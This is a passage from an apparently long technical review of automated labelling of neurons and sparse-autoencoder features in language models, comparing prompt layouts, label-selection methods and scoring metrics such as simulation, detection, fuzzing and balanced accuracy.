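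Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a label with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to hold up than one with 0.82. All 300 scores were in a narrow range at the top, where small differences may be mostly noise. A label with a score of 0.8 could still be much better than one with 0.1, since the audit didn't test any labels that low. But the result is a reason not to choose between two high-scoring labels by comparing their scores.

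Two labels can also both score highly without agreeing. If the strongest excerpts for the "small or minor changes" neuron all happened to concern small changes, "small changes" and "changes of any size" might both score above 0.8. Similarly, *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that crowdsourced evaluations are unreliable because they typically use only the inputs with the highest activations.

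### Labels with more than one reading

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the labels. GPT-4's label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it fires mostly on periods but also on question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope unclear. Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include lasagne.

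The ambiguity also affects the audit, because GPT-3.5 decided which words fitted each label. A narrower reading of "related to" would have produced different sentences and probably different error rates. Removing the ambiguous sentences helps, but it also removes the cases in which readers are most likely to disagree. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English for labels. Boggust and colleagues later tried something similar with pattern-like labels.

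### Whether the labelled neurons affect the model

Huang and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons influence what the model does by copying activations from one sentence to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation on the second sentence with its activation on the first should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

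They found no task in which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they tested groups of neurons. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. For each concept they wrote tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve perfectly, such as naming the capital of a country. They then changed a growing share of the neurons in the tested layers, starting with those whose labels for the concept scored highest. For comparison, they did the same with neurons in random order, and with neurons ranked by how selectively they fired on the relevant words in the test sentences.

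On most tasks, choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random. The exception was numbers, where the labels did better than random selection but far worse than ranking neurons by their activations. Unlike random selection, that ranking had an advantage because it used the words in the test sentences. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect, so there were important neurons to find, but the labels mostly failed to identify them.

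A related test on activations supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a labelled concept from the activations of one or more neurons. With one neuron, chosen by its label, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons the gap was much smaller, at 0.73 for neurons with similar labels and 0.69 for random ones. Huang and colleagues think the classifier had already used most of the relevant neurons by then. Another possible explanation is that any 16 neurons contain a good deal of information about a common concept.

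OpenAI never claimed that the labels described the neurons' effects. It noted in its announcement that a neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might count sentences.

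## The same unit labelled with different prompts and different evidence

OpenAI generated all its labels for GPT-2 XL with one prompt layout, which put each token of an excerpt on its own line beside its activation. Sentences printed that way are hard for a person to follow, so *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would write better labels from more readable excerpts. Later studies also changed the evidence. An explainer can work from texts that activate a unit or from the words that the unit makes the model more likely to produce, and the two labels may have nothing in common.

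### Five layouts for the same excerpts

Suppose an excerpt reads "The shop opens at nine" and a neuron fires strongly on "shop". OpenAI's layout, called Original in the study, lists each word on its own line with its activation, including zeros. Summary prints the sentence, followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, here just "shop". Highlight instead puts square brackets around those tokens in the sentence. HighlightSummary uses both the brackets and the list. A fifth layout, AVHS, also gives the activation values of the listed tokens, so it has nearly the same information as Original in less space.

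The table gives averages for prompt length in tokens, simulation score, and human rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Layout | Prompt length | Simulation, GPT-3.5 labels | Simulation, GPT-4 labels | Rating, GPT-3.5 labels | Rating, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
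| HighlightSummary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four new layouts scored significantly higher than Original. AVHS beat Original with nearly the same information, so the layout itself must have helped. Summary gave the explainer less information and scored highest. With GPT-4, the differences almost disappeared, and none was statistically significant overall.

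The ratings came from five of the paper's authors, who each judged labels for 48 neurons without knowing which layout had produced them. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, they picked Summary's as the best of the five 32.5% of the time and Original's 14.2% of the time. When GPT-4 wrote them, they picked each layout's label between 17.9% and 21.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking at random.

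The team also compared GPT-3.5's labels with the ones OpenAI had published for the same neurons. Across 3,880 neurons, the average cosine similarity was 0.85 for Original and 0.88 for both Summary and HighlightSummary. It is a little surprising that the plainer layouts scored higher, because OpenAI's labels came from GPT-4 working with the Original layout. The paper doesn't report the similarity between unrelated labels, so it is hard to know how much agreement 0.85 represents.

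The rating form shows five labels for one neuron in GPT-2 XL's first layer, without identifying their layouts. Three of them are:

- "words related to retail and stores"
- "words related to retail and products"
- mentions of retail terms, with "retailers", "shops" and "store" as examples

The labels about stores and about retail terms would probably pick out nearly the same texts. The label about products might also cover "shampoo" or "laptop", so it makes a different prediction.

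The study doesn't establish how much of this variation the layouts caused. It compares average scores and similarity to OpenAI's labels, but it doesn't compare a neuron's five labels with one another or report a comparison between repeated runs of a single layout. Boggust and colleagues found that labels in ordinary language rarely repeated exactly even when only the sampled examples changed, so some of the differences between "stores" and "products" might have appeared between two runs of the same layout.

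For GPT-4, the main advantage of the new layouts was their lower cost. At 2023 prices, labelling 1,000 neurons with all five layouts cost about $200 with GPT-4 and $2.50 with GPT-3.5. Summary's labels were about as good as Original's but required less than half as many input tokens. The shorter prompts also left room for more excerpts, since most of the models the team used could read only about 4,096 tokens at a time.

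### Examples, numbers and instructions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, also found that their explainer, GPT-4o-mini, produced lower-scoring labels with OpenAI's layout than with a prompt that marked strongly activating tokens inside the text. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found that numerical activations did slightly better than marked tokens, which they describe as a contradiction.

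These results may not actually conflict. The numerical prompt that Puri and colleagues used keeps the sentence intact and lists the most active words after it with their values. This format is closer to Summary than to Original, while marking tokens inside the sentence is closer to Highlight. Summary also beat Highlight when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels. All three studies are consistent with the idea that explainers do better when the text is easy to read, though the differences are small with stronger models.

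Puri and colleagues graded labels on four scores. For *clarity*, GPT-4o-mini writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare each one with ordinary texts. If P is the share of comparisons in which the written text activates the unit more strongly, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

A label that does no better than chance has a P of 0.5 and a clarity of 0. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on real texts, which GPT-4o-mini first sorts by whether they fit the label. *Purity* is low when texts that don't fit the label also activate the unit strongly. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the labelled concept.

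The table shows how the averages changed for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. It leaves out faithfulness, which barely moved.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From marked tokens to numbers | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| From no worked examples to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| From 5 activating sentences to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
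| From Neuronpedia's labels to new ones | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.69 |

Worked examples show the explainer sample units with good labels. Choi and colleagues found that one worked example produced better labels than several, the opposite of the trend in the table. They suspected that extra examples made the labels less varied, which would hurt a procedure that picks the best of many. But they noted that this can't explain why the effect also appeared when they generated only one label. They labelled neurons in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and graded the labels by simulation, so either the units or the scoring method could account for the difference from the table.

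The largest change in the table comes from replacing the whole procedure. Puri and colleagues attribute the difference between their labels and Neuronpedia's to the prompts and the preparation of the text. Their prompt tells the explainer to describe the highlighted tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless it is essential. For the invented "stop" unit, that instruction would favour "the word stop" over "negated commands". The prompt also lets the explainer answer that it found no concept, whereas a prompt that requires a label will produce one even for a unit with no visible pattern. These instructions could easily matter more than the choice between brackets and numbers, but the study doesn't test them separately.

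The averages also don't show how many labels changed meaning. A gain of 0.02 could come from slightly better wording on every feature, or from large improvements on some features and large losses on others. Puri and colleagues report that the scores varied widely between features.

### Keeping the best of many labels

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce generated many candidate labels for each neuron and kept the best, a method called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates. For each candidate, they gave the explainer a new selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating excerpts and, in the basic version, one randomly chosen worked example. They then scored every candidate by simulation on 20 strongly activating and five random held-out excerpts.

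They print five candidates for one neuron in Llama's last layer:

| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| "tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially 'A', 'B'" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" | 0.01 |
| Stability, reliability, or questions about quality | 0.08 |

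The labels about technical words are similar in meaning. The other three differ from them and from one another. The label about stability gives "stable" as an example, which contains both "ab" and "stab". The explainer may have detected a real spelling pattern but described the words' meaning instead.

The average score of these five labels is 0.25, but a researcher using best-of-k would publish only the one that scored 0.86. If one candidate in five describes the fragments, a single run of the explainer will miss that description 80% of the time. The chance that 25 independent runs all miss it is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. If the scorer reliably prefers that description, two researchers who each ran best-of-25 would almost certainly publish similar labels, while two who each ran the explainer once probably wouldn't.

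When a database publishes only the highest-scoring of 25 candidate labels and its score, readers can't tell how much the candidates differed. For a polysemantic neuron, half the candidates might describe legal clauses and the other half recipes. If the best label of each kind scored about 0.60, a difference of 0.01 would determine which concept the database left out. Publishing all the candidates, or at least the best few that differ in meaning, would avoid this.

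Choosing the best of k attempts also makes scores harder to compare. Choi and colleagues found that the average winning score rose with k, quickly at first and then more slowly. One set of labels can therefore outscore another partly because it had more attempts. On 100 neurons, automated labels chosen from 25 attempts each averaged 0.61, while labels by a human expert, who wrote about three per neuron, averaged 0.55. The expert could use the scores to revise each attempt, which may have partly made up for having fewer attempts.

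The highest-scoring label could also have won by chance on the particular texts used for scoring. To check, Choi and colleagues scored the winning labels for 100 neurons on a separate set of texts, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. This suggests that chance had little effect, but both sets had the same mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, so a label that was too broad could do well on both for the same reason that such labels did well in OpenAI's tests.

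Puri and colleagues found signs of this problem in the Transluce labels. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score was only slightly better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Low purity can mean that a neuron is polysemantic, but the labels that Puri and colleagues wrote for the same neurons had much higher purity, so at least some of the problem was in the labels. Scoring more candidate labels would not fix it, because the scorer would still give the same kind of label the highest scores.

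### Labels from the words a unit promotes

All the labels so far came from texts that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also wrote labels from a unit's effect on the model's next-word predictions, which they identified in two ways.

*Vocabulary projection* uses only the model's weights. When a feature fires, it adds a direction v to the model's internal activity. The model's final step turns internal activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so applying that step to v alone shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses:

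w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before it. The explainer receives 50 tokens from each end of the list w and describes what they have in common.

For *token change*, the researchers run the model on 32 short excerpts, first normally and then with the feature held at a high activation, and record how much each token's score changes on average. The explainer summarizes the tokens that change most.

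Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label against both what activates the unit and how the unit affects the model's output. In the trigger test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had a higher average activation. In the effect test, the model being studied wrote text with the chosen feature turned up or down, and again with each of two random features changed instead. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

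The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test for three groups of SAE features. "Feed-forward" features describe the output of a layer's feed-forward network, and "residual" features describe the running total that passes from layer to layer.

| Evidence for the label | Llama 3.1 feed-forward: trigger / effect | GPT-2 residual: trigger / effect | GPT-2 feed-forward: trigger / effect |
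|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three kinds in one prompt | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| The three finished labels joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

Activating texts clearly give better labels for what triggers a feature. The very low trigger scores are partly due to the test, which counts a feature as a failure if it stays at zero on all ten sentences. The advantage of output evidence in the effect test is much less clear here. It is at most 4.3 percentage points, and labels from activating texts scored slightly higher for GPT-2's residual features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report larger advantages in their main results, which include Gemma 2, but they call the effect test "fairly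 noisy".

Giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised the trigger score in every column, by 16 points for GPT-2's residual features. Joining the finished labels scored lower on triggers than using activating texts alone. The explainer seems to do more than combine separate descriptions, perhaps because the promoted tokens help it choose between plausible readings of the excerpts.

Output evidence can also provide labels for units that never fire on the probing corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as inactive and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed, and from labels based on those tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. But 73% of these successes came from prompts with just one token after a start marker, so they don't show that the features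 would fire on ordinary text.

The researchers read two labels for each of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, one generated from activating texts and the other from vocabulary projection. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the projection label was a more general version of the other label, and in another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. They considered only labels that passed both tests, so the percentages don't describe features in general.

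One feature was labelled "References to political events and milestones" from its activating texts, but its projection label described days, weeks, weekends and months. Its token-change label also mentioned weeks and weekends. Plausibly, the feature fires on texts about politics and makes words for periods of time more likely. Another feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", a combination that neither its activating texts nor its promoted words would suggest alone.

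A feature's input and output sides may diverge more in some models than in others. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features directly with the vectors that a model uses to read and predict tokens, which gave each feature a list of likely trigger tokens and a list of promoted tokens. They counted a list as meaningful if its top tokens were alike and a few tokens dominated it. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had a meaningful list of promoted tokens, while more than half did in the final layer. Trigger lists followed the reverse pattern and were rarely meaningful after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, the shares of features with meaningful lists of each kind rose and fell together across layers.

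Liu and Deng attribute the contrast largely to the models' design. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B uses two different ones. They counted meaningful lists, using cutoffs they set partly by inspection, and did not compare the lists with labels written from activating texts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the 41% similarity found in Gemma would hold in Llama.

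Even a match between the two labels can be weak evidence. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in shallow layers the promoted tokens often resemble the activating ones, so a label from the projection may only describe the activating tokens again. In middle layers, neither activating texts nor the projection reliably described the feature's effect. Some features may also have effects that no list of tokens would capture. Liu and Deng found features that strongly change where the next layer attends, and attention is how a model moves information between positions in a text.

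### Rewording, disagreement and different sides

Average scores can't show how two labels differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated new labels for 1,080 features from Neuronpedia's activating texts and found that 48% passed the trigger test, compared with 46% of Neuronpedia's own labels. They concluded that the two sets matched. This result justifies substituting one set for the other when comparing averages, but the two sets could have good labels for different features.

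A better check is to find a text on which the labels make different predictions. If no such text exists, the labels are rewordings, as "words related to retail and stores" and "words and phrases related to retail and stores" almost certainly are. For the neuron labelled both "retail and stores" and "retail and products", a sentence about washing with shampoo would separate the labels, because it mentions a product but no store. For the neuron with five candidate labels, "taxi cab" fits the label about word fragments but not the one about stability, and "trustworthy" fits only the one about stability. In both cases the labels disagree about what the neuron responds to, and a few activations could show which label is right.

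This check doesn't work on "political events" and "periods of time" if one describes when the feature fires and the other describes its effect on the output. Finding that the feature doesn't fire on the word "weekend" would be evidence against "periods of time" as a description of its trigger, but not as a description of its effect. Turning the feature up and reading what the model writes would test the effect. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes a similar point, that two features can have matching activation patterns but different effects on the output. A label should therefore state whether it describes the trigger or the effect, since "periods of time" could refer to either.

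Some apparent differences between sides may be bad labels. In one of the pairs with no clear relation, the label from activating texts was about notable places, organizations and events, and the projection label was about "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization". The token-change label for the same feature centred on the word "general". The feature may just promote "general" and related words, and the explainer may have inferred a theme that wasn't in the list. The projection label still passed the effect test, but GPT-4o mini only had to distinguish the feature's text from text produced with two random features, and the word "generalization" might have been enough for that.

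## EleutherAI's feature labels, scored by detection

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. OpenAI scored about 307,000 neurons this way, but SAEs for a single model can have millions of features. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic.

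These totals seem to cover only a very small test. At the post's prices for Claude, writing 1.5 million labels and testing each on one batch of five excerpts would cost about $8,900. EleutherAI's full test used 70 excerpts, or 14 batches, which would raise the total to about $58,000. The post's simulation price also covers only five excerpts, so detection is still far cheaper.

Paulo and colleagues later compared the methods on 100 excerpts per feature. The last two columns give the cost of scoring 100,000 features.

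| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70b | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Because the cheaper form of simulation needs token probabilities, researchers who relied on a leading closed model were limited to the token-by-token form.

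EleutherAI labelled the features of SAEs for two open models, Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b. Each SAE had between 16,000 and 262,000 features. Llama 3.1 70b wrote the labels, for about $200 per million, and also scored them. The code is public, and Neuronpedia hosts the labels.

Detection and fuzzing test only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little information, because an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere. A predictor could account for most of the variation by outputting the feature's average nonzero activation wherever it predicts that the feature fires, and zero elsewhere.

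### A detection score worked through

To build a detection test, EleutherAI sorted a feature's activating excerpts by strength and cut them into ten equal groups, or deciles. It drew five excerpts from each decile and added 20 random excerpts on which the feature didn't fire. The scorer saw the label and five shuffled excerpts at a time, with no tokens marked, and answered 1 or 0 for each. The score is the balanced accuracy:

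balanced accuracy = ½ × (hits / activating excerpts + correct rejections / non-activating excerpts)

If the scorer finds 45 of the 50 activating excerpts and rejects 19 of the 20 others, the balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925. Averaging the two rates gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes. If a label were so vague that the scorer matched it to every excerpt, the scorer would get 50 of 70 answers right, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

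The result depends on which deciles the test includes. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire most strongly on thunderstorms and more weakly on other bad weather, and have two candidate labels.

| | "bad weather" | "thunderstorms" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits in the strongest decile (of 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Hits in the other nine deciles (of 45) | 40 | 20 |
| Correct rejections (of 20) | 19 | 20 |
| Balanced accuracy, all deciles | 0.925 | 0.750 |
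| Balanced accuracy, strongest decile only | 0.975 | 1.000 |

"Bad weather" scores clearly higher across the whole range, but "thunderstorms" scores higher if the test uses only the strongest decile. The smaller test is also noisier, because one missed activating excerpt lowers the score by 0.10 when there are five and by 0.01 when there are 50.

A label with high balanced accuracy can still be wrong about most of the excerpts it matches in ordinary text. If the feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, a million excerpts contain 1,000 that activate it and 999,000 that don't. At the same rates as before, 90% and 5%, "bad weather" would match 900 of the activating excerpts and 49,950 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its matches would be right. However, the 5% rate comes from one false alarm in 20 excerpts, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 20%. Paulo and colleagues later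 used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, which narrows the range, but rare false alarms are still hard to measure.

EleutherAI noted that random excerpts are a weak test of a label's precision and tried two harder tests. One used counterexamples drawn from excerpts that activate features with similar directions in the SAE. The other, generation scoring, gave a model only the label and asked it to write ten texts that should activate the feature. In a trial with 300 labels, the model failed to write activating texts for a significant fraction of them. EleutherAI thought the labels might lack critical context, or the model might be bad at writing examples.

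### Fuzzing, embedding, surprisal and intervention

**Fuzzing** tests whether a label picks out the right tokens. EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each decile, marked the activating tokens in five, and marked random non-activating tokens in the other two. The scorer then judged which excerpts were marked correctly. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, an excerpt with "about" marked instead of "tight end" would be incorrect.

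A label can name the right tokens but miss the contexts in which they activate the feature. Such a label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, especially if the tokens are common, so the two scores together are more informative than either alone. In EleutherAI's early trials, though, the scorer "utterly fails" to recognise the incorrect marks. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model, so these early fuzzing scores are weak evidence about precision.

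**Embedding scoring** treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each excerpt into vectors, and the similarity between the two vectors is used to predict whether the excerpt activates the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random non-activating one. If three activating excerpts have similarities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and two non-activating excerpts have 0.5 and 0.2, the activating excerpt ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each would cost about $50.

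**Surprisal scoring** measures whether a label makes an excerpt easier to predict. For an excerpt x and a label z, the scorer computes

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the excerpt's text and z₀ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A label about banking should raise the probability of a sentence about a bank's branches more than that of a sentence about football. The score is again an AUROC, this time with excerpts ranked by information value.

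**Intervention scoring** tests a label for a feature's effect on the output. The researchers cut a prompt off at the first token on which the feature fires, strengthen the feature, and let the model write up to eight more tokens. A second model then estimates how likely the label is as a description of that text, and of text written without the change:

S = average log p(z | altered text) − average log p(z | normal text)

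If the label's probability is 0.5% after normal text and 2% after altered text, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.39. The explainer writes these labels from the tokens whose probability rises most, so they resemble Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change labels.

One feature in Gemma 2 9b made the model produce words about reputation. This effect was easy to describe, but the feature had no simple trigger, and its detection score was 0.6. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score may therefore mean that the label describes what activates the feature when its effect on the output would be easier to describe.

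### How the choice of examples changes the label

Paulo and colleagues varied one part of the labelling procedure at a time on a set of more than 500 features. The table gives median scores, with random labels in the last row.

| Labelling procedure | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random examples from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
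| Equal numbers from each activation band | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8b as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70b as explainer | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Human explainer (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
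| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Of the three sampling methods, using only the strongest examples gives the lowest fuzzing and detection scores but the highest embedding score, so the best method depends on which score is used. These differences are small compared with the spread between features. With random examples, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.62 to 0.84.

The choice of examples can change a single label's score by much more than it changes the medians. For the feature that fires on "buffer" and "Buffy", labelling from the whole range instead of the strongest examples raised detection by 0.19. For another feature, the strongest examples produced the better label. From those, the explainer wrote a label about food, including leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. From random examples, it wrote that the tokens "often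 precede or succeed prepositions, articles" and words for possession or quantity. This label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than a random label.

The weaker examples added information about the "buffer" feature but hid the pattern in the food feature. The prompt's ban on lists may have contributed, since a single sentence covering examples that look unrelated is likely to be vague. Labels based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating excerpts but missed more of the weaker activations.

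Paulo and colleagues warn that sampling equal numbers of activating excerpts from each decile can produce labels that are too broad to be meaningful. Labels made this way scored nearly the same as labels made from random samples. This is expected, because each decile contains a tenth of the excerpts, so 40 random examples will include about four from each.

Scores rose with the number of examples up to 40, then levelled off. Changing the length of the excerpts had no significant effect, although the median embedding score ranged from 0.65 to 0.70. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help either. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments, this prompting had led the model to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

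Replacing Llama 3.1 70b with the 8b version lowered all three scores, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller did about as well as the 70b model. Their similar median scores are good evidence that a cheap open model was adequate for this task, though these three explainers may have done well on different features.

### How far the scores agree

In EleutherAI's first experiments, the average of a label's detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with its simulation score. Paulo and colleagues then computed several scores for the same 800 labels. The scores were positively correlated, and fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, probably because both depend on finding the right tokens. Surprisal agreed least with the others.

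The team also compared the scores with human judgement. People rated how well 81 labels matched a total of 700 excerpts, on a scale from 1 (the label was unrelated to the text) to 4 (the label described the activation of the tokens). The rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Fuzzing's lead over detection may partly reflect the rating scale, since the highest rating refers to tokens.

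Individual disagreements are easier to interpret than the correlations. One feature fired on words such as "plus", and its label described logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. But that sentence isn't similar in meaning to the label, so the embedding score was only 0.43, which is worse than chance even though the label is useful.

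The opposite happened with a label about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, which scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned motion, so the similarity model could find them. But the label didn't specify which words mattered, and in one excerpt the simulator marked "waited" and missed "to close down". The low simulation score reflects a real fault, though the label still describes the topic fairly well.

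Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one scoring method. If two candidate labels for one feature had these opposite profiles, the choice of score would determine which label appeared in a database.

### Whether a score notices labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the formulas behind such scores. Its introductory example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. The last column gives balanced accuracy for comparison.

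| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". IoU and balanced accuracy both put "pet" first.

The paper turns this idea into two checks. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that fit a unit's correct label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the number of matches has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. The researchers required the score to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real image and language models and in idealised units that matched their labels perfectly.

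The table shows the percentage of real units whose score fell, for seven of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Half the matches removed | Matches doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 |
| AUROC | 95 | 59 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88 | 60 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99 | 100 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 |

Balanced accuracy, which EleutherAI used to score detection, often failed to catch labels that were too broad. AUROC, the basis of embedding and surprisal scores, often failed in the same way. Balanced accuracy gave the right answer for the pet neuron because half of the images activated it, but it is less reliable for units that rarely fire.

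Let q be the share of inputs that activate a unit. A perfect label matches exactly those inputs, and doubling its matches adds an equal number of false alarms, spread over the remaining 1 − q. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by

q / (2 × (1 − q))

For q = 0.1 the drop is about 0.056, which is easy to see. For q = 0.001 it is about 0.0005, too small to pass the test and far too small to notice when comparing two real labels. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the unit is, because after the doubling recall is still 1 and precision is 0.5.

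Switching EleutherAI's test to F1 would not be enough, because random excerpts rarely show that a label like "year 2000 and 2001" is too broad. If a feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, a test with 100 non-activating excerpts has about a 10% chance of including one that the doubled label wrongly matches. A purely random sample of about 100,000 excerpts would contain enough of these errors, and it would need to be that large to include 100 excerpts that activate the feature. Harder counterexamples, such as excerpts that activate similar features, are useful for this reason.

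Detection can still catch labels that are much too broad. If a label wrongly matches 5% of ordinary text, 100 random excerpts will produce about five false positives. The label about prepositions and articles correctly scored close to chance. Detection is likely to miss labels that are only slightly too broad.

The paper's second experiment used units with known functions, such as final-layer neurons that each represent one category. The researchers measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88 on all inputs but 0.66 on top-and-random inputs, a large drop given that only the sample changed. F1 averaged 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. This small gap suggests balanced accuracy is a reasonable way to reject labels for the wrong concept, even if it is poor at choosing between close alternatives.

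### Judging a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear pattern, that the explainer missed the pattern, or that the scorer misapplied a good label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the label to isolate the first possibility. They argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can express its meaning in a short phrase, as long as people can recognise new examples of it.

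Their main test, intruder detection, shows five excerpts. Four activate the feature and come from the same decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The activating tokens are marked, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The reader has to find the intruder, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

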